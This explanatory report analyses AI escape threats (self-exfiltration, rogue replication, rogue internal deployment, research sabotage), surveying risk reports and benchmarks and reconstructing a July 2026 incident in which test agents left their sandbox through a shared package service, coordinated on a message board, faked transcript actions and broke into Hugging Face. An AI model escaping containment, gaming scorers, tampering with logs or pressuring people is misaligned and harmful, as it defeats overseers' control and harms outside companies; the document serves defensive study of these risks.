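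The strength of this claim varies within the memo. The caption to its diagram says only that the two risks "can be" indistinguishable, while its conclusion says that the models themselves have become indistinguishable from human personnel. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that models that misbehave in artificial tests won't necessarily do so at work. They suggest that AI may pose the greater risk because agencies designed their insider programmes for people and those programmes may not cover models, which would be a difference that matters to defenders.

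The comparison works well for access. Terry Childs, the engineer responsible for San Francisco's fibre-optic network, used his legitimate administrative access to deny the city control over parts of the network. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state and hid it for decades. Neither had to break in, so better perimeter defences wouldn't have stopped them, and they wouldn't stop a misaligned model either. The usual controls on insiders also apply to models: limiting each account to the access its work requires, monitoring what it does, and being ready to cut it off.

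The comparison is weaker for the period before the harmful act. In guidance that the memo quotes, CISA wants organisations to engage with insiders who are "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". The word "path" suggests phases. An employee might start out loyal, develop a grievance or fall into debt, begin behaving oddly at work, and only later steal something. A manager who notices in time can offer help or quietly remove the employee's access.

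A model may not follow any such path. Its training is over before it starts a task, so a copy could be as likely to misbehave in its first hour as in its thousandth. An agent could still follow something like a path within a single long task, as it meets repeated obstacles and tries increasingly drastic ways around them. The phases would then last hours, and a defender would have to look for them in the records of that task, because nothing like a personnel file would show them.

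A harmful tendency in a model's weights is present in every copy, whereas one disloyal employee doesn't make the rest of the office disloyal. But an agency can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times before giving it any access, and employees would not tolerate such testing. The memo first recommends testing models adversarially in conditions that match their intended job. It also recommends continuous monitoring and controls that would still prevent harm if a model got past both the tests and the monitors.

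Self-exfiltration has no human counterpart. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that it could count as unauthorised disclosure, a cyber threat or even theft of government property. But a model that steals its own weights is both the thief and the stolen property, and unlike the files a spy takes home, it can go on working wherever it ends up. What happens after the theft therefore matters more than it does with a human insider.

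"Functionally indistinguishable" fairly describes the access problem and gives agencies a good reason to extend their existing rules to AI, but it is a poor guide to stages. The memo does start to divide insider activity by separating actions that do damage, such as leaks and theft, from behaviour that makes the damage worse, such as secretly gaining extra access, lying and undermining oversight. A defender who catches the second kind of behaviour may still have time to prevent the damage, but an insider whose ordinary access is already sufficient can skip some or all of it.

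### Replication as a sequence of events

In July 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". It concerned agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and handle unfamiliar problems in the outside world. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes some of the steps. The agent makes money, perhaps through freelance work or crime, and buys computing power to run more copies of itself, until it has a fleet of agents that no one can control. METR's test tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a rented server and writing a simple agent program.

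The sequence is a loop, since each new copy could earn money and make further copies. A control that prevents only some of the copying can therefore still shrink the population, if it prevents enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 copies and each makes two successors and then stops running, so the population doubles every generation. If a control prevents 40% of the new copies, each copy has 1.2 successors on average, and there are about 620 copies after ten generations. If it prevents 60%, each copy has 0.8 successors on average, and only about 11 copies are left.

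A control that fails four times in ten would be a poor barrier against a single theft, but here it is enough to shrink the population. One that fails six times in ten only slows the population's growth. The threshold between these two failure rates has no equivalent in a kill chain, where each control just lowers the chance of success. The calculation optimistically assumes that the controls keep working as the agents adapt. If the controls lapsed, a few surviving copies could start the growth again.

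It also assumes that somebody can apply the control. METR described a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, and the term has since spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, uses it for agents that learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that they keep running after their assigned task ends. Once such agents are spread across many organisations' systems, no single organisation has the authority to shut them all down. The framework treats the problem as being at the limit of what organisations deploying agents can handle.

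A developer can block little of this sequence. METR stated that its 2023 framework did not require a model to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. That was sensible for measuring abilities, because an agent could get loose in other ways, such as being released deliberately. But it means the sequence can begin after the developer has lost control, so banks, cloud companies and the police would have to supply most of the controls.

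*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes rogue replication as a larger version of a problem that a single organisation can handle, that of unauthorised sub-agents, where copies that an organisation believes it has shut down keep using its resources and acting in its name. Inside an AI developer, that would look very much like a rogue internal deployment. Unlike in rogue replication, the developer owns the machines and can switch them off.

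### RepliBench: replication as a set of abilities

An AI model's abilities are easier to test than a sequence of events that has never happened. Anthropic adapted METR's threat model to measure whether a model could make meaningful progress at gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, built a larger set of tests called RepliBench.

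AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups the RepliBench tasks it tracks over time under four headings:

- obtaining weights
- obtaining computing power
- replicating onto that computing power
- persisting there

RepliBench is meant to give early warning by tracking each ability as models improve. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. It has 20 evaluations, and AISI used 11 of them to compare models over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

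These scores, now out of date, show that the leading models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

An average score doesn't show how likely a model is to complete every step. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If it managed three of the steps 80% of the time and never managed the fourth, its average would also be 60%, but it would never succeed. The weakest ability matters more than the average, unless the model can find a way around the step that requires it. A model that could retry a failed step without being noticed would do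 better than either calculation suggests.

A step that is too difficult for the model also works like a control, but an unreliable one, because it disappears as models improve, without anyone deciding to remove it. In May 2026, Air, Reworr and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that publicly available models could replicate autonomously, in one case across four machines on three continents. The leading models of 2025 could reliably do much less in simplified tests.

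But the result is weaker evidence about escape from a developer, because anyone can download the weights of the models in that experiment, so those models don't need to steal anything under the heading "obtaining weights". Air and colleagues note that a rogue model at the frontier would have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might need specialised equipment and far more hardware to run them. The size of the most capable models may therefore hinder their escape for a while, though Air and colleagues expect replication to get cheaper with each generation.

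RepliBench also measures only ability. AISI defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit request to do so, but the benchmark gives models tasks and measures whether they can complete them. When AISI published its report, it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. By May 2026, frontier agents had attempted both self-exfiltration and self-replication in controlled evaluations, according to Air and colleagues.

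The other weakness of an ability test is that a model might deliberately do badly on it. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of this and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search could only find what the models wrote or visibly did. Defenders can therefore trust a high score more than a low one, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one it lacks.

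### Anthropic's pathways

To decide whether its own safeguards are adequate, a developer needs to know more than what a model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight pathways to catastrophe and rates each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be.

| Pathway | How often the model must misbehave | Complexity |
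|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor safety research | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, to help future misaligned models | Low | High |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High |
| Research sabotage inside other AI developers | Varied | Varied |
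| Sabotage of decisions inside major governments | High | Moderate |

The April report on Mythos Preview left out the last two. Anthropic had released that model to only a small set of outside customers, and judged the risks from external use low enough to set aside. A list of pathways thus depends on who is using the model as well as on what the model is like. (*Does research sabotage have stages that can be blocked?* deals with the sabotage pathways.)

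The pathways are alternatives, unlike the stages of a kill chain, so blocking one does not block the others. But one pathway can lead to another. For example, a hidden weakness in the code could make it easier for a later model to escape or start a rogue deployment.

The ratings for frequency and complexity help Anthropic decide what kind of evidence it needs. If a pathway requires a model to misbehave many times, the company would expect to notice a consistent tendency to misbehave beforehand. If the actions are complex, a model with limited abilities will probably fail at them. When neither argument applies, the company has to rely more on safeguards specific to the pathway.

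Monitors are more likely to notice at least one misaligned action when there are many of them. Suppose monitors have an independent 10% chance of noticing each misaligned action. They would notice at least one of three actions 27% of the time, but at least one of fifty actions 99.5% of the time. Self-exfiltration is closer to the three-action case, so a developer can't count on many small warnings, and each control on the theft itself has to be good.

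Anthropic also splits self-exfiltration into two parts, which is the closest its reports come to stages. In February, it expected the start of a theft to involve a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions. If the theft succeeded, the model would have to keep itself running elsewhere without being detected. This would take sustained, difficult work that was probably near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6. The model might run out of money or break down through technical errors even if nobody was looking for it.

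During the first part, the developer can intervene most easily but has the fewest chances to notice anything, although each action should at least be conspicuous. The pathway also covers a model that copies out another model's weights, so a developer that watched only for a model handling its own weights would miss some cases.

In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the model has to reduce its safeguards, launch the deployment, and use it productively for a sustained period while staying hidden. In April, Anthropic pointed out that a long-running agent would have to get past future safeguards as well as current ones, and would risk discovery whenever it tried. Time therefore helps the defender against an internal deployment, but it helps the model after self-exfiltration, because the developer's new safeguards don't reach a copy on somebody else's server. This is a good reason to treat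 the two as separate problems, even though they may begin the same way.

Between February and April, Anthropic became less confident in the factors that mitigate the risk of self-exfiltration. It rated internal monitoring as a moderate mitigating factor for Opus 4.6, but as a weak one for Mythos Preview. In February, it thought a model attempting self-exfiltration would "very likely" have to make this obvious in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it would succeed. In April, it changed "very likely" to "likely" and said only that the model would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. The February report also listed a model's limited ability to fund itself as a weak mitigating factor, which the April report omits.

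For rogue internal deployments, monitoring was still rated "weak", and the rating for the model's lack of inclination to try fell from "moderate" to "weak". Anthropic changed its overall assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous models". These are judgements by the company that built the models, and words such as "moderate" and "weak" don't translate into probabilities. The direction of change is still informative, because Anthropic used nearly the same headings two months apart and several of its ratings got worse. In its August report, Anthropic tries to calculate the risk, and *Do developers' risk reports show that their layers of defence are enough?* examines that calculation.

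In both reports, Anthropic suggested that even without strong controls against self-exfiltration, the benefit of catching a model in the act arguably outweighs the damage if it escapes. A failed attempt would certainly be valuable evidence, but the argument deserves some suspicion because it depends on the escaped model being fairly harmless. It gets weaker as models become able to do more after escaping.

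### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the categories of means, motive and opportunity to assess the most capable AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment and how hard it would be for the company to get rid of it.

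Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The company then decided what private information METR could disclose, and METR combined the results in a public report. The exercise assessed companies at a particular time and did not depend on a new model's release, which is appropriate because a model can do damage inside a company long before anyone outside can use it.

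METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence.

| Category | Question | Evidence from early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | Where progress was cheap to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| Motive | Might they attempt harmful actions? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. |
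| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

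Means, motive and opportunity are joint requirements rather than ordered stages, like the conditions in an AND branch of an Attack Flow diagram. In principle, removing any one of them prevents the rogue deployment. In practice, a developer can't do much about the means, because the agents are useful for their ability to finish a week's software work. It can try to train away the motive, but METR's evidence suggests that an agent needs only a hard task and a willingness to cheat, not a grand ambition. Most security controls therefore act on opportunity.

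The three requirements also affect one another. A model that gets better at stealth has more means, and the same safeguards leave it more opportunity. Anthropic avoids part of this difficulty in its reports by assessing only whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. Ability then counts in both answers, since a capable model may be better at concealing its aims during testing and at getting past the safeguards later. Under either scheme, a developer has to reassess its safeguards when a new model arrives.

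METR's conclusion contains something like stages, because it separates starting a rogue deployment, hiding it and surviving an attempt to remove it. The agents of early 2026 could plausibly manage only the first, and only on a small scale. This is reassuring if the company is looking, but the phrase "against an active investigation" applies only when somebody already suspects something, and the conclusion gives no estimate of how long that would take. An agent needs much less skill to keep a small, unsuspected deployment running than a large one that the company is trying to find.

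METR acknowledges some weaknesses in the process. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. Companies could also redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell whether one of the four was much more exposed than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of its earlier agreements.

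The bigger problem now is the exercise's age, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR has since assessed Anthropic twice for other purposes, but it doesn't appear to have published the planned exercise by early December.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on the internal version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information, but it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Neither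 document replaces a new assessment, at all four companies, of whether a rogue deployment could survive an investigation. The March conclusion is best read as applying to models that are no longer the strongest.

### One escape, described four ways

An invented case makes the four kinds of division easier to compare. An agent on a month-long project needs more computing power than it is allowed. It starts an unapproved copy of itself on the company's own chips, and nobody notices for a week. The copy then moves the model's weights to a rented server, where it earns enough money to keep running.

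| Division | The part of the story it covers | What a defender can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 sequence of events | Earning money, getting computing power and making further copies | Who outside the company could cut the model off |
| RepliBench's abilities | Getting the weights and computing power, copying itself and staying there | Whether the model is capable of each step |
| Anthropic's pathways | A persistent rogue internal deployment, followed by self-exfiltration | Which safeguards apply, and how much the company trusts them |
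| Means, motive and opportunity | The week inside the company | Whether the first copy could start, and whether it would survive an investigation |

None of these is a kill chain for escape, and none was meant to be. ATT&CK-style catalogues of rogue AI behaviour also appeared in 2026, including one from Google DeepMind in July.

Together, though, the four suggest a rough order for the case above. The agent gains access that its task doesn't include, starts an unapproved copy, moves the weights out, finds somewhere to run them, and keeps itself running. The developer can act directly on the first three steps, but blocking the last two depends mostly on other companies, which may not know about the model.

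Other attempts would take fewer steps. An agent whose job already involves handling weights might not need extra access, and it could move them out without starting a copy inside. A rogue internal deployment could stop after the second step and try to stay hidden. Of the three steps, self-exfiltration requires only moving the weights out, which METR's 2023 sequence, the oldest of the four, omits.

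## What does the July 2026 Hugging Face breach show about defending by stages?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The two companies had controls at nearly every stage of the attack, and several of these blocked something or raised an alarm. The agents still spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible.

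Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the break-in with OpenAI, so it records what Hugging Face knew at the time. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

### How a hacking test turned into a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent tries to build a working exploit for a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous security work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. They worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and had no direct internet access. All the agents got ordinary software packages from one internal service.

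Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they discovered that they could leave each other messages on the package service, and then found a way to reach the internet through it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the other for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6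 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day. Instead, they broke into another company while looking for a way around it.

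### A timeline from the primary documents

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except for the agents' last recorded action, which Hugging Face recovered.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages on the package service and, by 26 May, use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the service. An alert leads staff to the test run and the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
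| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. Staff discover the administrator access, rebuild the service and report the flaw to its maker. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route (00:06) and start a new message board (16:01). |
| 9–10 July | Agents take over an outside computer to work from, and find Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. |
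| 11 July | Agents extract internal data from Hugging Face (04:38) and run their first commands on its systems (16:07). |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines and copy private test data. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face cuts them off, and their last recorded action is at 14:14. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
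| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI (12:03) reveals a separate attack on its own systems. Staff start stopping the tests (17:37). |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and realise that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

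Accounts differ on when the breach was contained, partly because it had to be contained at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems on 13 July, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems six days later. OpenAI began its containment on 19 and 20 July, and on 29 July it shut down the last version of the research model it had found.

Accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted. The Decoder reported about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The agents were inside Hugging Face for roughly that long, but the count starts on 9 July, when they were still preparing on other people's computers. Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the full period as 9–13 July, or about four and a half days.

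### Which controls held?

The incident falls into six broad stages. OpenAI treats the last one, the attack on its own systems, as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

| Stage | Control | Did it hold? | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | No direct internet access | It blocked direct connections, but agents went through the package service | OpenAI, after more than 11 days |
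| Finding credentials and a base outside | Whatever security the accounts' owners had | No | The two companies, while investigating afterwards |
| Entering Hugging Face | Limits on what an uploaded dataset could make its machines do | No | Hugging Face, in about two days |
| Spreading through Hugging Face | Separate permissions for different machines | It stopped some attempts, but others succeeded within 13 hours | Hugging Face's tools raised signals, but staff did not connect them in time |
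| Taking data | A network barrier around private source code | No, because agents had stolen the credentials to pass it | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July |
| Attacking OpenAI's own systems | Permissions and monitoring | Permissions failed, but monitoring eventually raised an alert | OpenAI, 10 days after the first such attack |

OpenAI's repair of the package service lasted less than two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. Just after midnight on 8 July, the agents reached the internet through it again. OpenAI had closed the routes they had used before, but the agents needed only some path to the internet, and the service still had one so that it could fetch packages.

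Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the breach resulted from an ordinary design failure. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another and then gave them all access to one service with a network connection. The criticism is fair, because the agents used that service to exchange messages, reach the internet and bring back a stolen file. On a diagram, isolating the agents from each other and from the internet would have looked like two defences, but both failed through the same service, which made this a common-cause failure.

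Hugging Face had a different problem: several layers of its security software produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or combined them, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face eventually detected the attack by correlating such signals with the help of AI, but by then the agents had done most of their work. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

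The security company Elastic matched each stage of the break-in to detection rules that its products already had, which is a reasonable way to advertise them. But Hugging Face also had tools that raised signals, so more detection rules might not have helped unless somebody had acted on the alerts.

The events of 19 July at OpenAI show more clearly that an alert can come in time and still not stop an attack. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. At 14:43, the agents were reading stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They took full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A response three hours after the alert would have come before the agents controlled the machine, but after they had taken the secrets.

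### Two months of warnings

Hutchins and colleagues argued in the original kill chain paper that repeated attempts favour the defender, who can learn from each one. OpenAI had several chances to learn. An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, the on-call staff investigated an alert on 27 June, and responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over the package service.

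But the agents were learning too, because they left notes, tools and stolen credentials where later agents could find them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June, when earlier models had already left messages it could benefit from. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access without needing to find a new flaw.

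OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the June test continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so signs of hacking were less alarming than they would have been elsewhere. The company now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the message board's significance at the time.

Lockheed's method of tracing an intrusion forwards might have helped. On 5 July, the responders worked out what the agents had done to the package service and repaired the damage. If they had also asked why the agents wanted the access, they might have found the impossible tasks and the agents' plans to cheat, and kept the tests off for longer. Stopping the tests would have worked against any route out, including undiscovered ones. A brief pause would not have been enough, because the attack on Hugging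 Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after the repair.

### What would a stage model have predicted?

A stage model would have correctly described much of the sequence. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents followed what the company called "a standard escalation shape," exploring, setting up a way to send instructions, and spreading to other systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, divides it into two stages and nine phases. Most of these would be familiar to anyone who knows Lockheed's seven stages.

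The model would also have helped defenders choose sensible places for controls. The agents needed an outside connection to attack Hugging Face, and to reach its private data they needed to get onto its systems or obtain valid credentials.

Defending by stages would have helped much less with seeing the whole attack, because no single defender had all the information. OpenAI had records of the agents' preparations but didn't know that another company was under attack. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not where it came from. Its disclosure said the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone could download. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

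OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the break-in almost by accident. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

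Defenders also can't see the weaponisation stage in Lockheed's chain, but in this breach the attacker's computers belonged to a company that would have stopped the attack if it had known. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but not switch them off, which OpenAI could have done at any time. A stage model for AI agents therefore needs to include a way for the defender at one stage to quickly warn the defender at another.

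Hugging Face closed the hole, rebuilt its machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing the source of the attack. Its investigators hit an unexpected obstacle when safety controls in the commercial AI models they first used made the models refuse to analyse the attacker's commands. Forlini (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines.

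The number of agents would also have made a stage model hard to apply. Lockheed's model assumed that one intruder, or one team, would work through the whole chain. In July, one agent found the exposed credentials, others turned a single trick into a reliable way in, and hundreds more joined after the hardest work was done. An agent that joined on Saturday afternoon could start with access that others had stolen, so a monitor watching only that agent would have missed the earlier stages of the attack.

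Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% quickly took part. Communication between attackers isn't one of Lockheed's stages, but blocking it might have helped more than adding controls at several of those stages. OpenAI concluded that companies should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction or "proceed linearly".

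### What the outside reviewers could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In July, Forlini had suggested that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. The reviewers settled this question by reading the agents' written reasoning. They found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

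The reviewers also found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples they found were small tests aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Perhaps the monitors read a different record from the one the reviewers received. If an agent can rewrite the transcript a monitor relies on, it can fool that monitor at any stage. The agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, which was often explicit about the deception.

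The reviewers' assignment did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or what fixes OpenAI planned. The evidence on whether each control worked therefore comes mostly from the two companies, although OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report, but the reviewers wrote that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions.

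A more unusual weakness is that the reviewers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, because they had far too much material to read themselves. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests had run. It now requires risky code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, so one compromised service shouldn't open a path to the internet. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company and extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to its training runs and tests.

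The new response times may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause about an hour after the alert, before the agents reached the stored secrets. The rule also reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.

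According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that with the instructions and software from one of its products, the models tried to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym less than 1% as often as before. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the agents had done and what to look for. Paging people also isn't enough, since those who received the June alert investigated it and let the test continue.

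### How far one case can take us

People are investigating this incident because the sandbox failed. Sandboxes that hold don't get 38-page reports, so we can't use this case to estimate how often such controls work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only about 1,200 joined the message board. Some of the others may have tried to get out and failed, or they may have had tasks they could solve.

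The agents were pursuing a test score, not carrying out a planned escape. Neither company reports that the agents tried to copy their own weights, so the incident wasn't self-exfiltration. It also wasn't clearly a rogue internal deployment, because OpenAI had started the tests itself. But the agents went on to create administrator accounts and launch workloads that nobody had approved.

A model that was planning to escape would have good reason to be quieter. These agents discussed their plans at length and made thousands of failed attempts, and OpenAI still took more than 11 days to notice that they had gotten out. The agents also showed some restraint, which a more hostile model might not. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said in a comment quoted in Forlini's article that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems was set to simulate the action without performing it.

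However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off several of its usual safeguards. The breach is good evidence that the remaining controls weren't enough for these models, but it doesn't show whether the full set would have failed.

AISI, the government body behind the RepliBench tests, had its own incident that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The model had no sandbox to escape, so much depended on its own judgement. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model often agreed, when asked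 separately, that such an attack would be harmful. OpenAI's agents had also known they were doing wrong, so a model's ability to recognise a boundary is a poor substitute for a control that enforces it.

In December, AISI reported on a more controlled test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, although a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had never succeeded on the same network, so barriers that stopped a leading model in the summer no longer stopped its successors by the end of the year. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards,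 and no defenders were watching the network. The test therefore measured how well the barriers worked, not whether defenders would have noticed the models and cut them off, which is how the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

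## Does research sabotage have stages that can be blocked?

Research sabotage, unlike self-exfiltration, has no exit that a defender can guard. The model does an assigned task with the access it requires and submits a result. That result may be false or worse than it should be, but a model that isn't sabotaging the work can make mistakes that look exactly the same.

Some research sabotage has steps that a defender can block, though most come after the model has finished its work. For example, a false result about a new safety measure does little harm until somebody relies on it. Sabotage that makes each day's work slightly worse has hardly any such steps.

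### Four kinds of sabotage

Four of the pathways in Anthropic's risk reports concern an AI sabotaging its own developer's research. Diffuse and targeted sabotage damage safety research directly, while hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data cause harm later, through future models.

| Kind of sabotage | What has to happen before it does serious harm | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|
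| Diffuse | The model does poor work on a great many safety tasks | More errors or delays than expected |
| Targeted | The model tampers with an important experiment or system, and somebody relies on the result | The tampering, or a result that nobody else can reproduce |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | The weakness passes review and remains until a later misaligned model finds and uses it | The code, and later the attempt to use it |
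| Poisoned training data | Enough bad data reaches a later model to change its aims, and the change survives testing | The data, and later the new model's behaviour |

A single act of diffuse sabotage can be as simple as giving the wrong cause for a bug. It is harder for the model to do this very often without seeming much worse at safety research than at other work. In April 2026, Anthropic argued that rare, minor sabotage might escape notice but would achieve little, and that researchers would probably notice frequent, severe sabotage because they pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

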